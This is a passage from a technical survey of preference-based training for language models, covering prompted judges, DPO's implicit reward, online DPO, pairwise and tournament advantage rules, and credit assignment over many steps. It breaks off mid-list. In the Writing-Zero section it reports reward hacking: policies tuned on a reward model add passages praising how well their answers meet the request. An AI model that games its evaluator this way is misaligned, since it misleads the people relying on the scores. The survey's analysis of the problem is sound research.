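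Using a prompted judge removes the need to train an evaluator for the task, but a general-purpose model has often been through preference training of its own, so an earlier reward model may still have influenced its judgments. A prompted judge also makes it easier to change what the policy is trained towards. Guo and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to favour "helpful and very short" answers, and the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters' quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, though the starting model scored only 3.19. Ordinary RLHF would have needed new labels and a new reward model to make the same change.

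A prompted judge can also score single outputs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's scores matched human judgments more closely than its comparisons did, and it trains the policy on the scores. So a team can drop the trained reward model or switch to comparisons without doing both.

The claim that this method needs no reward model is weakest when a trained preference model supplies the comparisons. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes a network trained on labelled pairs. It takes a conversation and two possible replies, predicts which reply is preferred, and so supplies the comparisons for an online version of DPO. The pipeline again includes a second network that has to be trained and stored, and that may make errors on unfamiliar outputs. It also needs calibration, because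 Mistral's team had to adjust the sharpness of the network's probabilities to stabilise training. The preference model that Munos and colleagues used for their policy gradient has the same drawbacks. In these cases, "no reward model" means only that no network gives a score to a single output. This still matters in one respect, because a network that takes both outputs as input can represent circular preferences, which no set of scores can.

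### DPO and its implicit reward

DPO drops the reward model by a different route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual RLHF objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises it has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

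Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula follows from rewriting the objective for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$.

In the apology example, the warm, stiff and grudging notes have starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and scores of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes them with probabilities 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The penalty keeps the policy from writing the warm note every time.

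Rafailov and colleagues then run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, the log-ratios are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. Each is 1.03 below its true score, so the gaps between them are still 1.

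For the policy in training, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the implicit reward:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training the policy on this loss amounts to fitting a reward model that uses the policy's own parameters and whose scores are $s_\theta$. Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* stresses that people often miss this and think DPO trains a policy without a reward.

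How does this differ from a policy gradient on comparisons? For a pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, let $m$ be the difference between their implicit rewards. Averaged over the judge's verdicts, the DPO update for the pair is

$$\beta\,\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \sigma(m)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}.$$

The comparison-based policy gradient has the same form, with 1/2 in place of $\sigma(m)$. At the first step the policy equals the starting model, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = 1/2$, and the two methods move in the same direction if the pairs come from the policy. They diverge afterwards because DPO fits the judges' preference rates, while the policy gradient increases the policy's win rate. If judges prefer the warm note to the stiff one 73% of the time, DPO stops pushing the two notes' probabilities apart once $m$ reaches 1, because $\sigma(1) =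 0.73$ and the implicit reward matches the judges' preference rate. The policy gradient still has a weight of +0.23 for that pair, and only the KL penalty limits how far it pushes them apart.

This is also why DPO can learn from fixed data. A policy gradient averages over the current policy's outputs, so older outputs need a correction and soon become useless. The DPO loss is valid for pairs from any source, and training doesn't require generating new outputs. The starting model can process the whole dataset before training, which halves peak memory use, according to Lambert. DPO is also useful when fresh feedback is available. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models to specialised knowledge, uses DPO before on-policy reinforcement learning to teach such things as the model's identity and output format with fewer resources.

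The theory behind DPO's closed form covers only single decisions and tasks in which each action has one possible result, as Zhang and Ying explain. This includes text generation, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, but excludes environments that respond at random. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Some of the lost probability may go to outputs that nobody has compared.

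### Online DPO

Fixed preference pairs contain no information about mistakes that the policy starts making later. Guo and colleagues therefore collected comparisons during training. At each step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, a prompted language model acted as the judge and compared them, and they applied the DPO loss to the resulting pair. They queried the judge with the answers in both orders and averaged its scores, which doubles the number of calls but removes the preference for whichever answer comes first. Human raters clearly preferred the trained policy's answers to those from offline DPO.

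With PaLM 2 Large as the judge comparing outputs during training, the online policy's summaries beat the offline policy's 82% of the time, as rated by Gemini Pro. The win rate was only 36% when the judge was as small as the policy.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why fresh pairs help in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Good outputs may be rare in the starting model, so most comparisons of its outputs reveal little about them. Each update makes good outputs more common, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative. In their simplified setting, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while any method confined to the starting model's outputs can need a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. The proof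 assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy has a simple linear form, so the gap may be a different size for a language model.

Later work has kept the fresh pairs but often replaced the prompted judge with a learned evaluator, even though DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues score several answers with their 8-billion-parameter reward model and train DPO on the best and the worst. They found that updating the model that writes the answers only every few steps works about as well as updating it every step, and makes generation easier to run in parallel. Mistral's version of DPO uses a trained preference model and replaces the hard labels of winner and loser with probabilities. Any answer stuck in an endless loop automatically loses.

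### Why keep a reward model?

A reward model gets more use out of each label. A comparison-based policy gradient uses a label for one update, or perhaps a few, before the policy has changed too much to reuse it. A reward model trained on that label can keep applying what it learned to outputs that no person has seen.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses this in an algorithm that updates the reward model and the policy together. Apart from a small added constant, the weight in its policy gradient is the same preference advantage as before, the win probability minus 1/2, but the probability comes from reward-model scores. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes sixteen answers and a simulated person compares two of them. The policy learns from that pair and from the pair of highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It also learns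 from two pairs for each of 64 other prompts that get no feedback from the simulated person, so it trains on four pairs per label.

The reward model also helps choose which pairs to compare. An ensemble of small networks on top of it estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the algorithm asks about the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the algorithm used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The best of the team's attempts to update the policy without a reward model improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of the online version with a reward model.

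This is direct evidence against dropping the reward model when labels are scarce, but the set-up favours using one. The simulated person was itself a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose between answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes. Real people's choices fit that model less closely. Choosing informative pairs doesn't always help, either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in online DPO with trained reward models as judges. In one comparison on harmlessness, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy had a win rate of 87.5% with actively chosen pairs and 86.3% with random ones, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

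Scoring with a reward model also takes little compute, because the model reads each output once. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes scoring outputs singly as the most computationally efficient option. If a judge instead compares every output in a group with every other, the number of calls grows with the square of the group size, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose reward model was no larger than the policy, used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and 8 more for inference.

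A stronger judge can change that balance, even when it only gives scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert could use up to 32,000 tokens to reason about a plan. Having it score every output gave an upper limit for performance, but the paper calls this "not practically tractable" for training language models. Its own method consults the expert only occasionally and uses a second copy of Haiku for routine scoring, so that copy stands in for a judge that needs more compute, as a reward model stands in for people.

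Finally, a team can test a stored evaluator before using it for training. The simplest test is to check its predictions against human choices it has not seen, as Ouyang and colleagues did. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) tests judges trained to compare two answers by having each one pick a winner from eight answers in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compares the winners with reference answers from a benchmark. On creative writing, the best judge's picks had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those of a judge trained with a variant of GRPO. The tournament replaced a full training run with each judge, which would have taken far more compute.

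Trained preference models can be tested in advance, as reward models can, and so can a prompted judge whose model and prompt stay fixed. A changing group of people is much harder to test this way. But a tournament doesn't update the policy, so a judge that chooses well among eight ordinary answers may still fail once a policy has had thousands of steps to learn which answers the judge picks.

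## How is the signal computed when a language model samples several answers?

When comparisons replace the scores in GRPO, the algorithm needs a rule for which answers in the group to compare, because a group of 16 contains 120 pairs. The judge can compare every pair, compare each answer with one answer drawn from the group or with a fixed high-quality answer, or run a tournament. The choice affects how much compute the judging takes and which answers training reinforces.

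Suppose a user asks for a toast for a colleague's retirement party and the policy writes four, labeled A, B, C and D. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, and all its comparisons fit that ranking.

### Comparing every pair

The judge makes six comparisons. A wins three of them, B two, C one and D none. For a group of $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is its share of wins minus 1/2:

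$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} z_{ij} - \frac12,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ and 0 if it picks $j$. (If the judge may declare a tie, as the one for tool-using agents in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* can, a tie can count as 1/2.) The four toasts get +1/2, +1/6, −1/6 and −1/2. These weights always add up to zero, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. The other answers in the group are samples from the same policy, so each weight is also an unbiased estimate of the preference advantage.

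The estimate is less noisy than one from a single comparison, because each answer in a group of 16, for example, is compared with the 15 others. But a group of $G$ answers requires $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for a group of 4, 28 for 8 and 120 for 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

Some methods use scores other than plain win rates. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to avoid leaking private details when they act for a user. A judge rates each pair of answers from −2 to +2 in both orders, and an answer's reward is its average margin over the others. In image generation, Pref-GRPO already used win rates over all pairs. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) rewards each image with its Copeland score, a tally of its pairwise results, because adding one poor candidate can change which image a judge picks from a set.

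*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings and uses them as rewards. This reintroduces latent scores like those in the Bradley-Terry model, but they apply only to the answers in one group, and no network has to predict them for new answers.

### Think-RM's matrix of preference strengths

A win count ignores how clear each win was. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep that information in one version of their judge, which names the better answer and rates the difference from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Another version only names the better answer. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason at length before it compares two answers. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote ten analyses of each pair in a dataset of human preferences. The team trained the judge on the longest analysis that reached the human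 verdict, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

For each prompt, the verdicts fill a matrix whose entry $d_{ij}$ is positive if the judge rates answer $i$ better than answer $j$ and negative if it rates it worse. The judge compares each pair once, and the algorithm sets $d_{ji} = -d_{ij}$. If the judge gives strengths, the entry is the signed strength. Otherwise, it is +1 or −1 divided by the length of the judge's reasoning, because Hong and colleagues take long reasoning as a sign of a close decision.

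The advantage of an answer is the sum of its row, divided by a measure of how large the entries are overall:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{j} d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}.$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero.) The formula comes from GRPO. If every entry were a difference between two scores, $r_i - r_j$, the sum of a row divided by $G$ would equal the answer's score minus the group mean, and the squared entries would give the standard deviation of the scores. The formula would reproduce GRPO's advantage exactly, without requiring the individual scores.

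The table shows the computation for the four toasts in three cases. In the first, each toast is one step better than the next, so A beats D by 3. In the second, A beats every other toast by 3, and the margin between any two of the others is only 1. In the third, the judge picks the better toast in each pair without giving a margin, and its reasoning is equally long for every pair.

| Toast | Even steps | A far ahead | Direction only |
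|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.16 | +1.42 | +1.06 |
| B | +0.39 | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| C | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| D | −1.16 | −0.79 | −1.06 |

When A is far ahead, B falls slightly below average, so training discourages it even though it wins two of its three comparisons. A judge that says only which answer is better, not by how much, can't detect this.

The denominator also keeps the update small when verdicts conflict. Suppose the verdicts form a cycle, so that A and B win two comparisons each and C and D win one each. Applying GRPO to these win counts would give advantages of ±0.87, because it divides by the standard deviation of the counts, which is small. With direction-only verdicts and reasoning of equal length, the formula from Think-RM gives ±0.35, because its denominator depends on the size of the entries, which stays the same however the wins are distributed.

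Hong and colleagues used this signal to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts from the *Helpful and Harmless* dataset. They sampled four answers per prompt, so the judge made six comparisons per prompt, and half of their sixteen processors ran only the judge. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer. The benchmark also includes a win rate adjusted for length, because such judges tend to favour longer answers.

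| Training signal | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 24.5 | 2,296 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 33.1 | 27.5 | 2,300 |
| Comparisons, judge trained on short human explanations | 40.3 | 31.9 | 2,430 |
| Comparisons, Think-RM giving direction only | 47.2 | 31.6 | 2,838 |
| Comparisons, Think-RM giving strengths | 42.7 | 31.9 | 2,574 |

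The policy that scored 47.2% gave answers 24% longer than the starting model's, which may explain part of its score. After the adjustment for length, the policies trained on comparisons were within half a point of one another, so neither the long reasoning nor the strengths made a visible difference on these prompts. All of them stayed about four points ahead of the policy trained with the reward model.

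That gap is hard to attribute to the use of comparisons, because the policies may differ only because one evaluator was better than the other. All the judges and reward models were trained on only 4,000 to 6,000 pairs, and Hong and colleagues found that this shortage harmed the Bradley-Terry model most. With 6,000 training pairs, the Bradley-Terry model agreed with people on 75.6% of held-out pairs from the same dataset, while Think-RM agreed with them on 81.5%.

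### Comparing with one answer from the group

The number of comparisons falls to $G-1$ if one answer serves as the reference for all the others. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, call their version Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO picks one answer from the group at random, and the judge compares the whole group with it. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. Unlike GRPO, BRPO does not subtract a group mean or divide by a standard deviation.

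Jia and colleagues state that the advantage has an expectation of zero, which is why they leave out the normalisation. The four toasts provide a simple test. Each row of the table takes a different toast as the reference:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1/2 |
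| Average over all four references | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Average without reference A | +1 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | 0 |

The mean advantage, averaged over all four references, is −1/4 because the reference can't score higher than itself, so it always gets −1 under the definition. For a group of $G$ answers, the mean is $-1/G$.

The algorithm chooses the reference answer without regard to its quality, so the constant −1 works like a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But it adds some noise, because the update for the reference carries no information about how good that answer is.

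BRPO also has a filter, which brings the mean advantage to zero in this example. It discards a prompt if the absolute value of the group's summed advantages exceeds 0.6 times the group size. Jia and colleagues added it because almost every answer gets the same verdict against an unusually strong or weak reference, and training might then overfit to superficial features of that reference. With A as the reference, the sum is −4, so the filter removes the prompt. The sums for the other three references are −2, 0 and +2, which are all within the limit of 2.4 and average zero. The average weights are then exactly twice the all-pairs advantages. The claim of zero expectation is therefore false for the advantages as defined, but it holds after filtering as long as the judge ranks the answers consistently.

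The filter has drawbacks in larger groups. With 16 answers and a consistent judge, it discards the prompt whenever the reference ranks among the top four or the bottom three, which happens in 7 of 16 cases. The mean over the remaining references is again zero. But the best four answers now beat every reference the filter allows, so each has an average advantage of +1, whether it ranks first or fourth. Comparing every pair of answers would still distinguish them.

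BRPO counts ties as losses, which causes a bias that the filter doesn't remove. If a fifth of all pairs in a group of 16 tied, the mean advantage before filtering would be −1/4. Answers that tie often would also get too little weight. The same problem arises when the judge votes several times, since an answer gets +1 only if it wins every vote. Jia and colleagues leave open whether an answer with mixed votes should get 0 instead of −1.

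Jia and colleagues draw the reference answer at random. They first considered keeping the best answer from an earlier group as the reference for the next round of training, which would set a higher standard. They rejected this because the policy improved quickly, leaving the stored answer too weak for an informative comparison. They also objected that a judge that only compares pairs would need an additional scoring model to find the best answer consistently. This objection is less convincing, because counting wins across all pairs or running a tournament can rank a group without a scoring model. They report no scores for the rejected version.

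Another option is to generate the reference separately. In *RRC* (2026), the current policy writes the reference by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The reward is the probability that a judge prefers the sampled answer to the greedy one. This reference stays up to date and varies less in quality than a randomly sampled answer. However, a greedy answer isn't a typical sample from the policy, so the average win rate against it need not be 1/2.

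*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, replaces the +1 and −1 with graded scores. The judge is a general-purpose model that isn't trained for the task. It first lists the differences between an answer and the reference, then chooses criteria that fit those differences and rates the answer from −2 to +2 on each. A tie on a criterion now counts as 0. The reward is the weighted average of the ratings, plus a bonus or penalty for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

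With the same policy and training data, this signal gave an average score of 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a reward model and 69.4 for scoring each answer on its own under the same principles. Most of the gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The reward model scored one point higher on EQ-Bench.

### How Writing-Zero trained its judge and its writers

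The *Writing-Zero* experiments, run at Alibaba mainly on Chinese data, concern creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The judge is a learned evaluator that began as Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. It reads two answers, writes principles suited to the request, criticises both answers and then scores each from 0 to 10.

A reward model helped select the judge's training data. Jia and colleagues started with about 30,000 pairs of written answers with recorded preferences. They kept around 10,000 in which the reward model scored the preferred answer high and well above the other. From these they took 1,000 pairs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques of each pair in both orders. Claude favoured the answer shown first about 60% of the time, so they kept only the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the recorded preference in both orders. They fine-tuned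 the judge on those critiques, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, with a smaller reward when its two scores were less than 2 points apart.

Jia and colleagues ended this last stage early because training had become too slow, though they think a better judge was still possible. The training procedure skips any pair that the judge gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, and eventually it was skipping more than 95% of pairs.

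They then trained two writers with the judge and BRPO. Writing-Zero started from the pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning on writing. Writing-R1 started from a model that the company had already fine-tuned. For comparison, they trained both starting models with GRPO and a reward model. The table gives scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on the team's own test set of 211 user requests:

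| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pretrained | Reward model, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pretrained | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Reward model, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

From both starting points, training with the pairwise judge produced the better policy on the team's test set, while training with the reward model produced the better one on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues mark the score of 8.87 as probably inflated because that policy's answers had begun to turn into gibberish early in training. They do not mark the score of 8.77, which is also higher than Writing-R1's.

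The test set also has a weakness, because neither its requests nor its scorer came from an outside group. The scorer is another reward model, which the team trained on human preferences between answers to the same requests. The team reports that this model agrees closely with human judgments.

Answer lengths are more direct evidence of reward hacking. Policies trained with a reward model often add a passage explaining how well the answer meets the request. Such passages averaged 417 in length (the paper gives no unit) for the policy trained from the pretrained model with the reward model, 58 for Writing-Zero and 125 for the company's fine-tuned model. Total answer length averaged 1,872 with the reward model and 1,292 for Writing-Zero.

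However, a run that collapses into gibberish is a weak baseline. Stronger regularisation or stopping earlier might have prevented some of the collapse. Comparing the two runs from the fine-tuned model is a fairer test, and the lead on the test set there is 0.24 points instead of 1.01.

Human raters also compared answers to 166 requests. They rated Writing-R1 better than the fine-tuned model it started from in 47 cases, the same in 106 and worse in 13. They rated it better than the policy trained with the reward model in 28 cases, the same in 120 and worse in 18. Training clearly improved on the starting model, but the difference between the two signals is uncertain. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur almost one time in five.

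Before policy training began, the reward model was a more accurate evaluator than the pairwise judge. On the team's own preference data, it picked the preferred answer in 64.7% of the creative-writing pairs and 62.8% of the everyday-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise judge. It also scored higher on both public benchmarks, RewardBench and the Chinese part of M-RewardBench. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since the reward model was trained on all 200,000 of their preference pairs.

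An accuracy of 57.5% is not far above chance. If the errors were random, the average BRPO update would be only 15% as large as with a perfect judge. Eight votes per pair raised the accuracy to 59.2%. Unlike random errors, a consistent preference for long explanations does not average out over many prompts.

This could explain how training with the less accurate evaluator produced a writer at least as good, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The two set-ups differ in the evaluator, the amount of data it learned from, and how the algorithm turns its output into advantages. Training the same policy with BRPO on the sign of the reward model's score differences would have separated the algorithm's effect from the evaluator's.

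### Comparing with a fixed answer of high quality

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed-reference rule as a baseline for their own method. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 7,500 prompts. During training, a prompted judge, Qwen3-235B, compared each of the policy's answers with GPT-4o's, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. GRPO then subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The judge makes one comparison per answer, so 4, 8 or 16 per prompt.

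They also had the same judge score each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference. The average over six benchmark measures was as follows:

| Policy | Before training | Scores from 1 to 10 | Comparison with GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.3 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Comparing was about four points better than scoring for both policies, although scoring did better on two of the six measures, one of them for creative writing. The advantage disappeared when the judge scored answers against a list of criteria written for each prompt, which gave averages of 40.1 and 67.1. The fixed answer may therefore help mainly by showing the judge what a good response to the prompt looks like, which a list of criteria can do as well.

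A strong reference causes the opposite problem to a weak one. If the reference is GPT-4o's answer and the policy beats it only 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no wins about two thirds of the time, which makes every advantage zero. At a win rate of 30%, this happens for only about 6% of prompts. Using a random answer from the group as the reference avoids this at any level of ability.

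### Running a tournament

A knockout tournament also takes $G-1$ comparisons, but its results depend on how the toasts are paired. If B faces A in the first round, B finishes with no wins, the same as D. Over all possible draws, toasts A, B, C and D average 2, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 wins.

Averaging over repeated tournaments reduces the effect of the random draw, but the averages don't approach the all-pairs win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Most of the reward goes to the winner. B's average of 2/3 is below the group mean of 3/4, so training would slightly discourage the second-best toast, whereas all-pairs comparison would reinforce it.

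Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, change both the draw and the reward. The policy writes one answer by greedy decoding, and the judge compares all the others with it. The results determine a seeding, which keeps the strongest answers apart in the early rounds. After the knockout, the algorithm ranks the answers by how far they got and breaks ties by their average scores. The rewards are then evenly spaced, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst:

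$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}, \qquad \text{rank}_i = 0, 1, \dots, G-1.$$

For the four toasts, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same as their all-pairs win rates. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same tournament and formula. Even spacing is a drawback when the answers are nearly equal in quality, because the tournament still ranks them and the normalised advantages are as large as they would be for four very different answers.

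*Reasoning Arena* (2026) judges each answer as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the whole group. The judge compares it with the best, median and worst answers so far. These opponents are not chosen at random, so an answer's raw win rate would depend partly on which opponents it faced. The method therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results to account for each opponent's strength.

The number of comparisons per prompt under each rule is:

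| Rule | Formula | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference from the group | $G-1$ | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| One fixed answer | $G$ | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout with a random draw | $G-1$ | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout | $2G-2$ | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Best, median and worst so far | up to $3G-6$ | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Every pair | $G(G-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 | 120 |

For a group of four, the seeded knockout saves nothing over comparing every pair. For 16 answers it needs a quarter as many comparisons.

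Zhang and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by making fewer comparisons. They trained travel-planning agents with groups of eight answers and measured how often two other models preferred the agents' plans to a set of baseline plans. On average, the agents' plans were preferred 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after training with every pair compared. The seeded knockout reached 32.5% with half as many comparisons. A double-elimination tournament with a random draw, in which an answer is eliminated after two losses, used about as many comparisons as the seeded knockout and reached 30.2%. Comparing each answer only with the greedy one gave 27.8%.

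This suggests that seeding helps and that a single reference loses useful information. But the seeded knockout also beat the all-pairs rule on two of the five kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues think the seeding filtered out noise. Those two wins could also be chance variation between training runs, in which case some of the smaller gaps between the rules may be chance too.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, repeat a randomly drawn knockout and give an answer one point for each win. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports with the help of web searches, sampling eight reports per prompt. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted with criteria for each question, was the judge. The table shows judge calls per prompt, training time up to the first evaluation, and the scores on a research benchmark after one and two passes through the training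 data:

| Signal | Judge calls | Hours | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

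Using three tournaments gave the best score after one pass but the worst of all the comparison-based signals after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. However, each figure comes from a single training run, so random variation could explain much of the pattern. The same model judged the reports during training and scored them on the benchmark, which probably favours policies that learned to write what it scores highly. The best of the five scoring methods reached 50.7 after two passes, the same as comparing every pair.

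The number of judge calls is a poor guide to training time. One tournament used fewer calls than separate scoring but took five times as long, probably because the judge has to process two long reports in each comparison and each round can't begin until the previous one has finished.

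## How does it work when a task takes many steps?

So far a whole answer has counted as one action, so one verdict was enough to reinforce or discourage it. By contrast, a robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward might take a hundred steps per trip, observing its position and choosing a movement at each one. A trip's sequence of states and actions is its trajectory, and the total reward along it is its return. When a judge compares two trips, the simplest update gives every action in the winning trip a weight of +1/2 and every action in the losing trip a weight of −1/2. This still works on average, but it also reinforces the bad steps in the winning trip.

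A preference between two long trajectories gives very little information about any one step. Suppose all steps matter equally and their quality varies independently, following a normal distribution. With a hundred steps per trajectory, the one with the better tenth step is preferred in only 53% of comparisons. With a thousand steps, the figure falls to 51%.

Yu compared two ways of assigning credit on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. When every action received the result of comparing whole runs, the average final return after two million steps was −39. When the algorithm compared runs at every step, based on what happened from that step onwards, the return was 1,094. GRPO with the simulator's true reward showed a similar gap (2 with whole-run credit and 1,123 with per-step credit), so the failure came from whole-run credit rather than the use of comparisons. On CartPole and Acrobot, two easier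 balancing and swinging tasks, both kinds of credit worked equally well.

### Why luck breaks DPO

DPO has another problem with such tasks. Suppose the robot can take a corridor, which always gives a return of 1, or a shortcut across a courtyard. The courtyard gate is open on 70% of trips. The shortcut gives a return of 2 when the gate is open and −2 when it is locked. The shortcut's average return is 0.8, so the corridor is better.

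DPO's implicit reward depends only on how likely the policy and the starting model are to take the actions. Two trips on which the robot chose the shortcut therefore get the same implicit reward from that choice, whether the gate was open or locked. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the trip with the open gate 98% of the time, and no setting of the policy's parameters can reproduce that preference. DPO's closed form raises the probability of every high-scoring trajectory, which here would include raising the probability that the gate is open, something the policy cannot control. Text generation has no such outside randomness, so DPO's derivation holds there.

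When a task takes many steps, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy's actions add up to the return, minus the value of the starting state, minus every change in value due to chance. Comparing two attempts that begin in the same state cancels the starting value but leaves the changes due to chance.

This can make DPO prefer the wrong route. The shortcut wins 73% of its comparisons with the corridor when the gate is open and 5% when it is locked, or 52.6% overall. DPO fits one number to that overall rate, so it favours the shortcut. Converting each pair's win probability to log-odds before averaging gives $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$, which is the shortcut's average return minus the corridor's.

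### Turning votes into a difference between policies

Zhang and Ying use that order of steps in ZPG (Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient), their algorithm that nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm uses only estimates of how good each policy is and never differentiates anything. In full, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of the policy's $d$ parameters, and make a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
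2. Run both policies $N$ times and pair up the trajectories.
3. Show each pair to $M$ people and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the second policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share to log-odds and average over the pairs. This estimates how much better the second policy is.
5. Move the parameters along the estimated gradient

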